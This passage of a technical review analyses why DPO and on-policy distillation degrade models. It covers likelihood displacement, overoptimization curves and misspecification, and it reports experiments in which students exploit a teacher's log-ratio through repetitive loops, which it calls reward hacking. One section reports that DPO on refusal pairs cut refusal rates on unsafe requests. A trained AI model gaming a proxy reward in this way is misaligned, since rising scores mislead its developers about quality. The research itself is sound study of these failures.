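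Margin losses can also make a policy worse on prompts where the starting model already matched human preferences. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the starting model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 4.05 nats. DPO adds this margin to the starting model's log-odds, which were already correct, so the policy ends up giving A 98.9% of the time. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves a general result for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, any such loss that improves the policy on prompts where the starting model was poor also moves it away from the ideal on prompts where the starting model matched human preferences.

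### Optima that abandon the preferred answers

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed DPO's loss when each answer occurs in only one pair and the policy can set every answer's probability separately. They showed that the loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and every preferred answer keeps some probability above zero, however small. Such a policy could give only preferred answers, or it could put almost all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. β changes how fast training approaches such a policy but not which policies are optimal.

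This proves only that bad optima exist. To see whether gradient descent would head for one, Fisch and colleagues analyzed a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently and ignores order. An invented case with a four-word vocabulary (the, cat, dog, sat) and three-word texts shows what happens. People prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". Because the texts differ in one word, each step of training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount:

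| Margin (nats) | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.4 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 90% |

The preferred text's probability rises at first but falls once the margin exceeds 1.4 nats, even as the loss continues to improve. The probability moves to "cat cat cat", which just repeats the word that distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability moves towards such texts in general, and that the preferred text loses probability faster when the two texts are similar. A real language model uses context, so it needn't repeat one word like this. But it also has to lower some probabilities when it raises others, and the loss doesn't penalize it for lowering the probability of words that both answers share.

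They bring back the explicit reward model, training it on the preference pairs. They then train the policy so that β times the margin between two answers matches the difference between the reward model's scores. If the scores differ by 2 and β is 0.1, the target margin is 20 nats. This target is always finite. The program can compute all the scores in advance, so training remains almost as simple as DPO.

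The policy inherits the reward model's mistakes, so Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five reward models. The policy is allowed to match whichever model fits best, while a penalty discourages it from giving low probability to answers the starting model would write. Matching score differences can't prevent those low probabilities, but the penalty can because it acts on absolute probabilities. Without the penalty, the method's guarantee requires pairs that cover every possible answer, as IPO's does.

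The robustness test used training sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries. The longer summary was labelled as the preferred one in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. The reward model that had supplied the original labels then scored the trained policies. This model tended to favour longer summaries. When the training data favoured shorter summaries, all the distilled policies beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the data strongly favoured longer ones, distilling from a single reward model worked best. On a dialogue dataset with no artificial bias, the difference was small. The ensemble's policy beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO's policy did so in 64.2%. Distillation therefore seems most useful for protecting against skewed preference data.

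### Probability that moves to the opposite answer

In the bag-of-words example, the lost probability went to nonsense. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can also go to fluent answers with the opposite meaning. They call it likelihood displacement whenever the loss improves while the preferred answers become less likely. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

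Their simplest experiment trained a model with DPO on one prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and answers of one token each. The models had first learned to give the preferred token. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, taken where the preferred token had fallen furthest:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
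| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

Earlier explanations attributed displacement to the number of training examples, the length of the answers or the initial fine-tuning. None of these can fully explain it, because it also occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and in base models without the initial fine-tuning. It occurred under IPO's loss too, so aiming for a finite margin does not prevent it.

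The cause is how a model represents tokens. The model computes an internal state from the text so far, and a token's logit measures how well the token's vector lines up with that state. To widen the margin, training moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

Suppose each vector is a single number for agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the state towards agreement. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", a push of 2 units leaves 24% on "No", 0.4% on "Never" and 76% on "Yes". The log-probability margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by exactly 2 nats, which is what the loss rewards, but the push towards milder answers has moved the model past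 "No" to "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but subtracting two similar ones still removes most of what they share, in this case the meaning "no".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement from the model's internal states. Let H₊ be the sum of the states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

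$$\langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2$$

and a higher score means that the model represents the answers more similarly. The researchers sorted a large preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The order of the groups matched the degree of displacement perfectly. Pairs with high scores made the preferred answers much less likely, while those with low scores made them more likely. Counting how many edits separate the two texts predicted almost nothing, so two answers can look different on the page and still be too similar for the model. Pairs with a longer rejected answer also tended to score higher, simply because more terms enter the first part of the formula.

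The most worrying result comes from safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to each unsafe request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out requests. The familiar trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain these drops, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. Training on pairs of refusals appears to have made refusals less likely in general, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "No" less likely.

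Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores reversed the effect and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that made refusals fall again. This filtering discards at least 85% of the data, though most of the discarded pairs contained little information about refusing. Another remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's loss, which rewards the preferred answer for its own likelihood. This term does distinguish between the rows of the first table, since −35 gets a higher reward than −60. Adding it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering led to higher refusal rates.

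Displacement may often be harmless outside such cases. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, presumably because the probability usually shifts to answers about as good as the preferred ones.

### How quality changes as training continues

The clearest measurements of decline under DPO compare the policy's quality with its KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured such curves for conventional reward models, by training policies against a proxy reward and scoring them with a separate "gold" reward model. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

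$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants a and b depend on the experiment. The score rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), then falls, losing the whole gain by d = e^(a/b). The second distance is e times the first, so on any such curve the score returns to its starting value at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) asked whether methods without a separate reward model behave the same way. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third margin loss called SLiC. They gave the policies different KL budgets by varying β, since a lower β lets a policy diverge further from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-preferred ones.

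Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao's formula fitted them well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found this decline across a wide range of KL budgets, often before the policy had finished one pass through the training data, so repeated examples can't be the only cause. Infinite margins can't be the only cause either, because IPO also declined.

DPO overoptimized even with a penalty on length, so length is only one of the features that the policy pushes too far. Smaller models and policies with tighter KL budgets relied on length more, perhaps because it is an easy feature to change when a policy can't change much.

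Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show how severe the decline can become. They also trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and compared DPO with their own method, χPO, at two values of β:

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
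| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual setting, with a β of 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. When β is lowered to 0.005 and training runs for four passes, DPO's summaries almost never win.

### A stronger penalty than KL

χPO rests on the argument that KL divergence charges too little for large departures. KL averages the policy's log-ratio to the starting model, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 1,000 instead of 6.9. A steep price makes sense because a learned reward is least reliable on answers that the starting model rarely writes.

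Huang and colleagues combine both penalties. The resulting loss is DPO's with log z replaced by z + log z, where z is the ratio for an answer. They also clip extreme margins. When z is 10, the new expression is 12.3 instead of 2.3, so the policy can reach the same margin with a much smaller increase in a preferred answer's probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the best policy under KL alone can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely. The combined penalty lowers that limit to around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

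In theory, χPO improves on DPO by a large margin. Huang and colleagues constructed an example where DPO's shortfall from the best policy shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best choice of β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs. Going from a thousand pairs to a million would halve DPO's shortfall and divide χPO's by about 32. They also prove that DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term can fail in the same example. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' success with that term, since a method without a general guarantee can still work on a particular dataset.

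However, the change doesn't fix the opening example. When the preferred answer falls from −50 to −60, its z is 0.00005, and adding that to log z makes no practical difference. Without clipping, the loss is still 0.049. The guarantee relies on an assumed limit on how far the implicit rewards of any two answers can differ, including answers outside the data. This assumption rules out a policy that moves its probability to unseen text, but a loss computed on the training pairs can't enforce that limit everywhere. χPO's steady win rates are encouraging, but Huang and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

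### Failure with unlimited clean data

Most of these explanations involve too few labels, noisy data or training that goes on too long. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail without any of these problems. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent every possible distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are texts, so it can't adjust each answer's probability separately, and often no setting of the parameters gives log-ratios that match the true reward. DPO then finds the closest match it can, and which match is closest depends on which pairs appear most often in the data.

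Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The starting model gives each the same probability. The policy has only one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the first answer's probability therefore always lowers the second's. Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People correctly prefer the first, 73% of the time. With β at 2, DPO fits this exactly by setting θ to 0.5:

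| Answer | True reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 33.3% | 50.6% |
| Second | 3 | 33.3% | 18.6% |
| Third | 1 | 33.3% | 30.7% |

The average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, although every label was fair and the margin is finite. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would have moved θ the other way, because it accounts for the effect on all three answers. DPO would also have moved it that way if most comparisons had been between the first and second answers.

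A policy with one parameter is one extreme, and Fisch and colleagues' policy, with a separate parameter for every answer, is the other. Language models have elements of both, since they can fit almost any set of training pairs but can't change one refusal without affecting others.

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, gives every training answer an adjustable number that the loss adds to its implicit reward. A penalty confines these numbers to the part of the reward that, to a first approximation, wouldn't change the best policy. The numbers can then absorb what the policy can't express, so training doesn't distort the policy to fit it. After training on general preference data, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of the questions correctly in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before training. The advantage is large, but the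 method's own developers reported it, and they tested a model from 2024.

### Where matters stand in 2026

The problem persists despite several announced solutions. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that observed DPO driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and looks for penalties that would prevent it. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that handle images as well as text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still called displacement a critical issue for direct alignment methods, the family that includes DPO. It argues that pairs with very similar answers suit a margin loss poorly but can still provide useful local information. It looks for small parameter changes that raise the preferred answer's likelihood and lower the rejected one's, which is a stricter test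 than widening the margin.

These papers don't establish how often displacement harms released models, and researchers who propose a fix have some reason to stress the fault. Fisch and colleagues name Llama 3 and OLMo among the major projects that have used DPO. Developers can also combine several defences: stopping early, adding a supervised term, removing near-identical pairs and collecting new preferences on the policy's own answers as it trains. Huang and colleagues credit the last of these with reducing overoptimization, because it adds labels for answers the policy has started to give. But collecting those labels costs more and isn't always possible.

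The 2026 papers make it hard to believe that better models or larger datasets have made the plain loss safe. Displacement is easy to detect, since the training program already computes the preferred answers' log-probabilities and can record whether they fall. Checking whether it is benign requires sampling from the policy, because the lost probability has gone to answers that aren't in the data.

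## What text appears when a policy is trained on the ratio?

DPO trains on answers collected in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers, so training can reinforce text that scores well under the teacher but that nobody would have put in a dataset. This text is often better than what the student generated before. When it is worse, it is usually long and repetitive.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

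For each token it writes, the student earns the teacher's log-probability for that token minus its own. With p as the teacher and π as the student, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where R_t is the credit that token t receives. In the complete version, a token gets credit for itself and for everything after it:

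$$R_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \log\frac{p(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}$$

This follows the gradient of the KL divergence over whole answers. Most current programs keep only the first term of the sum, which is less noisy but ignores how a token affects later ones.

Cui and colleagues rearrange the objective to show which part acts as the reward. Averaged over the student's choices at one position, the objective is

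$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}\left[\log p(v)\right] + H(\pi)$$

where H is the entropy, which is higher when the student spreads its probability over more tokens. The teacher's log-probability is the reward, and subtracting the student's own log-probability amounts to a bonus for variety. The outcome therefore depends on how well the teacher's log-probability judges text that another model wrote.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is an early report of students exploiting this reward. Distillation had usually minimized the KL divergence of teacher from student, which pushes a small student to cover everything the teacher might write, including more than it can manage. Gu and colleagues minimized the divergence of student from teacher, so that the student could concentrate on a few kinds of answer to which the teacher gives high probability. When they used the complete version of the credit,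 students, especially small ones, sometimes wrote repeated phrases that got high scores from the teacher. Because that version sums over later tokens, it also favoured short answers, and students learned to give empty replies.

They sampled each token of the training answers from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student to reduce the repetition, and divided the credit for later tokens by the number of those tokens to discourage empty replies. With these changes, the method worked well for its time. GPT-4 gave the answers of a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 44.7% of the score it gave human-written answers, compared with 38.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.4% for the teacher. LLaMA-7B reached 76.4%, close to its teacher's 79.0%.

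### Why a loop scores well

A small student can't copy its teacher exactly, so it has to settle for some imperfect habit. These invented figures compare three habits by the log-ratio of teacher to student:

| Habit | Total (nats) | Average per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer: 1,000 tokens at −0.05 | −50 | −0.05 |
| Loop: 20 tokens at −1, then 980 at −0.001 | −21 | −0.02 |
| Empty reply: one end token at −10 | −10 | −10 |

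The ordinary answer loses a little reward at every token because the small student's predictions are slightly off. Starting the loop brings a large penalty because the teacher doesn't expect it, but afterwards both models predict each repetition almost perfectly, so the loop loses almost nothing more. The empty reply has the best total reward, while the loop has the best average per token. These results match the two problems in *MiniLLM* and suggest that dividing by length, which discourages empty replies, makes loops more attractive.

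Crediting each token only with its own log-ratio removes the comparison between whole answers, but loops can still grow. Suppose the student repeats a phrase once more with probability 0.95, while the teacher's probability given the same text is 0.99. As the update moves the student's probability towards 0.99, the average loop grows from 20 repetitions towards 100. If the teacher assigns a low probability to the first step into the loop, the update also discourages that step, but the penalty is only that step's own log-ratio and doesn't account for the thousands of wasted tokens that follow.

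Narrow credit therefore helps explain why long loops aren't penalized. It can't be the whole cause, because Gu and colleagues credited every later token and still saw repetition. In both cases, the teacher confidently predicts that the repetition will continue.

Yu and colleagues measured this confidence by isolating the repeating unit from loops that students had fallen into and building prompts with different numbers of copies. With sixteen copies, the divergence between student and teacher on the same following tokens fell by a factor of 63, and the teacher's predictions became more certain. When the teacher continued students' loops by always picking its most probable token, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. On a fixed set of maths problems, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after it.

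The student learns very little from positions where the two models agree in this way. When Yu and colleagues trained only on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training on the 20% where the models disagreed most raised it to 14.6%. Nearly every position inside a loop is in the high-agreement group.

*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. Answers suddenly grow longer, then answers cut off at the limit dominate the training data and accuracy drops sharply. Cui and colleagues' student collapsed even though they averaged over each answer's tokens first, so that long and short answers counted equally. The collapse therefore can't be due only to loops contributing more tokens to each update than short answers do.

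Larger students can also develop this problem. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a study of long-context reasoning, Intern-S2-Preview improved modestly while its answers became longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, lost accuracy as its answers grew rapidly. One of the paper's two remedies is to leave special tokens out of the training signal. This is consistent with the rival explanation in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, that the student learns not to stop because the teacher marks the end of an answer differently. Runaway length can evidently start in more than one way. Once an answer is long enough to repeat itself, the teacher's confidence in repeated text can reinforce the repetition.

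### A successful pair and a collapsed one

The fullest comparison of success and failure is that of Cui and colleagues, who ran two pairs for 100 rounds each. In every round the student wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. These are the results on the AIME papers of 2024 to 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Hit the length limit (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
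| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The first student ended up much like its teacher, but the second wrote text that its teacher almost never writes. Severe repetition explains only part of this, since at least 61% of the second student's answers ran to the length limit without it. In some of Cui and colleagues' examples of long answers, the model restarts its reasoning again and again, and in others it mechanically repeats a result. Accuracy could still rise because the checker takes the last boxed number in an answer, even if the answer never properly ends.

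The failure was not visible in the training curves, since the loss and average reward settled as smoothly for the second pair as for the first. For both pairs, the trained student's answers were quite probable under the initial student, so training had mostly selected from what the student could already write.

Cui and colleagues scored the student's answers from before training by average log-ratio per token, then sorted them into ten equal groups to see which kinds of answer scored highest. For the successful pair, higher-scoring groups had shorter answers and more correct ones. For the collapsed pair, accuracy was near zero in every group, and higher-scoring groups had answers that were longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. One answer in the top group is almost entirely "T 10", repeated over 2,000 times until it reached the length limit. Another has ".slfwith" on 2,155 lines.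 Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters led to a similar failure, so using a larger teacher did not prevent it.

Training then followed these preferences. To measure how far, Cui and colleagues took a fixed set of the initial student's answers and calculated how much less probable training had made each one. Their selection gap is the average drop for the tenth of answers that the teacher scored lowest, minus the average drop for the tenth that it scored highest. The gap grew to 0.07 for the successful pair and to about 26 for the collapsed one. The second figure probably doesn't measure preference alone, because a student that has concentrated on loops will give almost any other text a very low probability. Still, the student had plainly learned what its teacher rewarded, so the collapse is a case of reward hacking, in which training raises a score that doesn't measure what its designers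 wanted.

Even the successful student gained less than its accuracy suggests. Cui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from the initial student and from students trained by two different teachers. The trained students were right more often on most of the problems the initial student could already solve (91% of them with one teacher and 84% with the other). But after further sampling and checks by hand, there was no problem that only a trained student had solved. The initial student solved 73 problems in all, and the trained ones solved 65 and 63. Those totals exaggerate the difference because the initial student alone got extra attempts, though only on problems where it was behind.

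A student has difficulty learning anything new because it is trained on its own samples. The expected push towards a token is the student's probability for it times its log-ratio. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens that teachers favour and students neglect have a median probability of about 0.0002 under the student. If the teacher gives such a token a probability of one half, its log-ratio is 7.8 nats, but the student writes it so rarely that the expected push is only 0.0016. In practice, the token usually never appears in training. By contrast, the student already produces a few loops, so the teacher can reward them from the first round.

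Cui and colleagues tried two repairs on the collapsed pair. In one, they masked every answer that reached the length limit, so that those answers had no effect on the update. The student's answers at first deteriorated much as before, then recovered. Average accuracy after training, measured on three AIME exams and the easier AMC 2023, was 13.2% with masking and 10.2% without, although only about a tenth of the sampled answers still contributed to training. Masking also raised average accuracy from 10.4% to 10.9% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and from 10.5% to 13.1% with the 30-billion-parameter one. These differences are small for tests with four attempts per problem, but the recovery in length and repetition was clear.

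The other repair, a warm-up, replaced the base student with one already trained on worked solutions by supervised fine-tuning. This student rarely wrote the overlong answers that the teacher favoured, so training had few to reinforce. It never collapsed, and it reached 16.4%, partly because it started out better.

Both repairs would also help if a mismatch in end tokens between the student and the teacher had first made the answers long. Masking drops answers that never stop, and a warm-up can teach the student to stop as the teacher does. The repairs alone therefore don't identify the original cause. The ranking from before training is better evidence for reward hacking, because it shows that the teacher already favored repetitive answers.

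### Reward hacking or mismatch?

The same pair had already failed in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the failure to a mismatch between the two models. Li and colleagues distilled two teachers of broadly similar accuracy into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was Qwen3-4B. The other was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, so its reasoning should be closer to that of another base model. This second teacher shared more top candidate tokens with the student at the start, and it produced the better student. Teacher-student overlap later became similar in the two runs, but the difference in accuracy remained.

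In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the share of top candidates that student and teacher had in common rose from 72% to 91%. In failing runs it barely changed. They found that even a failing teacher's reward correlated with correctness across answers, and concluded that the reward was informative but too flat around the student's current behaviour for small updates to follow.

That seems to conflict with the ranking by Cui and colleagues, whose highest-scoring answers were almost all wrong, but both can be true. A score can correlate with correctness overall and still be highest for loops, and training moves the policy towards the highest scores. Cui and colleagues' initial student also got only 0.2% of its answers right, so there were almost no correct answers to rank highly under any score.

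The masking experiment supports reward hacking as the explanation for what happened during training. The teacher, initial student and problems were unchanged, so the initial mismatch was the same, but the student recovered once overlong answers stopped earning reward. Mismatch remains a plausible reason why the reward was so poor to begin with, since the teacher was scoring text unlike its own. Li and colleagues also recommend a warm-up, which would help under either explanation because it would bring the student closer to the teacher and remove most of the loops.

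### Matching the teacher and getting worse

A student can also lose ability while still writing normal text. Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and R1-Distill-1.5B, the checkpoint it had been trained from with reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, as expected, since the reward is highest when the student matches the teacher. When they used R1-Distill-7B as the teacher instead, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B on their tests. The two teachers apparently make nearly the same predictions on text that the student writes, so the larger one's extra ability hardly affects the log-ratio.

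Larger models behave similarly. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths and science tests to 38.5%, within 3.6 points of its teacher, Qwen3-14B. Distillation then lowered the student's average to 28.4%, while its divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. The average reward is minus this divergence, so it rose as accuracy fell. Without the reinforcement learning, a brief warm-up on the teacher's correct solutions raised post-distillation accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented a later decline.

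A small divergence was also a poor guide to choosing a teacher. Acikgoz and colleagues found that, for students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the initial divergence was lowest with the 32-billion-parameter teacher, but that teacher produced the least accurate students. The share of the student's tokens that had a positive log-ratio before training was a better indicator. For two of the three students, the teacher with the highest share was the best of the three teachers.

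### Separating the teacher's training from its starting point

These regressions make sense once the reward is split in two. If p₀ is the checkpoint that the teacher was trained from, then

$$\log\frac{p}{\pi} = \log\frac{p}{p_0} + \log\frac{p_0}{\pi}$$

The first part rewards whatever the teacher's training changed, and the second pulls the student towards the teacher's starting point. For a teacher made from R1-Distill-7B, the second part is the same reward that undid JustRL-1.5B's training.

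In *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured both parts for such a teacher, Polaris-7B, with R1-Distill-1.5B as the student. The gradient from the pull towards the teacher's starting point was about twice as large as the gradient from the part they wanted. They replaced this pull with one towards the student's own starting point, which is zero when training begins. After 100 steps the new student scored 47.9% on maths, while ordinary distillation peaked at 46.5% after 195 steps. This took 28 GPU-hours instead of 43, including the time spent running the extra model. With a single teacher the benefit was mostly speed, since the two students later approached a similar level. With three teachers at once, the new version scored 33.5% and ordinary distillation 29.4%, though the new version was slightly worse on science and instruction-following.

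Using the student's own likelihood as the denominator can also reward bad tokens. A token earns a positive reward whenever the student gives it a lower probability than the teacher does, even if it is a bad token that both models rightly consider unlikely. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a faulty answer says that water cooled below freezing turns into steam. The ordinary reward is positive on the words "into steam" because the student gives them a lower probability than the teacher does, whereas the log-ratio of the teacher to its own base model is negative on those words. This is one of three examples that another language model generated and the researchers then curated, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

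Fang and colleagues apply the same idea to the student. Their update uses the log-ratio of the current student to its own pretrained base, but only at tokens where its sign agrees with the teacher's signal. Without this restriction, the reward would presumably strengthen any tendency the student had already acquired, so the restriction matters a lot. Across five teacher-student pairs, with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised average maths accuracy by 7.8 to 10.4 points over ordinary distillation.

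### Raising the weight

Yang and colleagues kept the ordinary reward and added a multiple of a fixed log-ratio, which gives each token

$$\log\frac{p(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} + (\lambda - 1)\log\frac{p(y_t)}{q(y_t)}$$

where q is a frozen reference model and λ is the weight. A weight of 1 is ordinary distillation.

They tested weights from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. The student was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, and the teachers were copies of it that had been through reinforcement learning on maths or code. Between 0 and 1, accuracy and answer length both rose steadily from the student's level to the teacher's. At 1.25 the student overtook its teacher:

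| Model | Four maths tests (%) | Three coding tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student at a weight of 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student at a weight of 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The gains over ordinary distillation are modest (1.5 and 1.3 points), but they don't seem to result from an undertrained teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the maths teacher only to 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% in 50 steps of distillation. The same weight also helped with a much larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, raising the maths average from 23.1% to 25.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 42.6% to 45.3% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

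At 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy dropped. The fixed log-ratio then has only half the weight of the ordinary term, so even a relatively small weight can cause these problems. Yang and colleagues suspect that inflated log-ratios are the cause, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Answers also kept getting longer as the weight rose past 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards are biased towards length. A simpler explanation may be enough, which is that reinforcement learning had lengthened the teacher's answers and extrapolation takes every change from that training further, whether or not it was useful.

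When teacher and student differ in size, dividing by the student's initial likelihood also rewards general differences between the two models. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dividing by the likelihood under the teacher's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, with 4-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. This gave better results on both maths and code than using the student's checkpoint. However, developers don't always release the teacher's earlier checkpoint, and running the larger reference model takes more compute.

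### Rewarding a single likelihood

An experiment that rewarded likelihood under a single model, with no subtraction, helps show what the denominator contributes. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with an added rule that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. When the reward depended only on the program's check, the model learned to obey the rule and neglect the request. They then added a bonus for answers that were likely given the request alone. The bonus equalled 0.1 times the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token under the frozen starting model. Only answers that satisfied at least one rule received it.

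| Training reward | Rules satisfied (%) | Quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Program's verdict | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verdict plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

The bonus more than tripled the length of the answers and cut their rated quality by about half. The share of adjacent token pairs in an answer that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which added only about 0.03 to the reward. The bonus depends on an average, so length alone did not increase it. The answers grew because repetition is easy to predict, and more of it raises the average.

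Quality had already fallen to 2.16 without the bonus, so the bonus was not the only cause of the loss. Adding it changed how the answers failed, from being too short to be useful to being long and repetitive.

A fixed weaker model in the denominator should remove much of the incentive to produce repetitive text. In the original contrastive decoding experiments, repetitive text had a log-ratio of 0.21 nats per token, compared with 0.62 for human text. In on-policy distillation, the average log-ratio is never positive, so a repetitive loop, which scores almost zero, gets close to the best possible average. Subtracting the denominator model's log-likelihood therefore protects against loops only if ordinary good text can score well above zero.

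### Degenerate text, adversarial text and the missing experiment

Degenerate text, such as loops, padding and answers that never end, is well documented in policies trained on the ratio. It appeared in GPT-2-sized students in 2023 and in a 35-billion-parameter student in 2026, under several training programs and with both ways of assigning credit.

The evidence for adversarial text is weaker. The line ".slfwith" printed 2,155 times is adversarial as well as degenerate, because its high score comes from the teacher predicting repetition well, whether or not the text means anything. However, the initial student had written it by chance, and training only made such text more common. "NetMessage", a token with a huge log-ratio that neither model would normally write, came from a search during decoding. None of the training runs described here produced a clear example of that kind. The most likely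 place to find one is the instability at a weight of 1.5.

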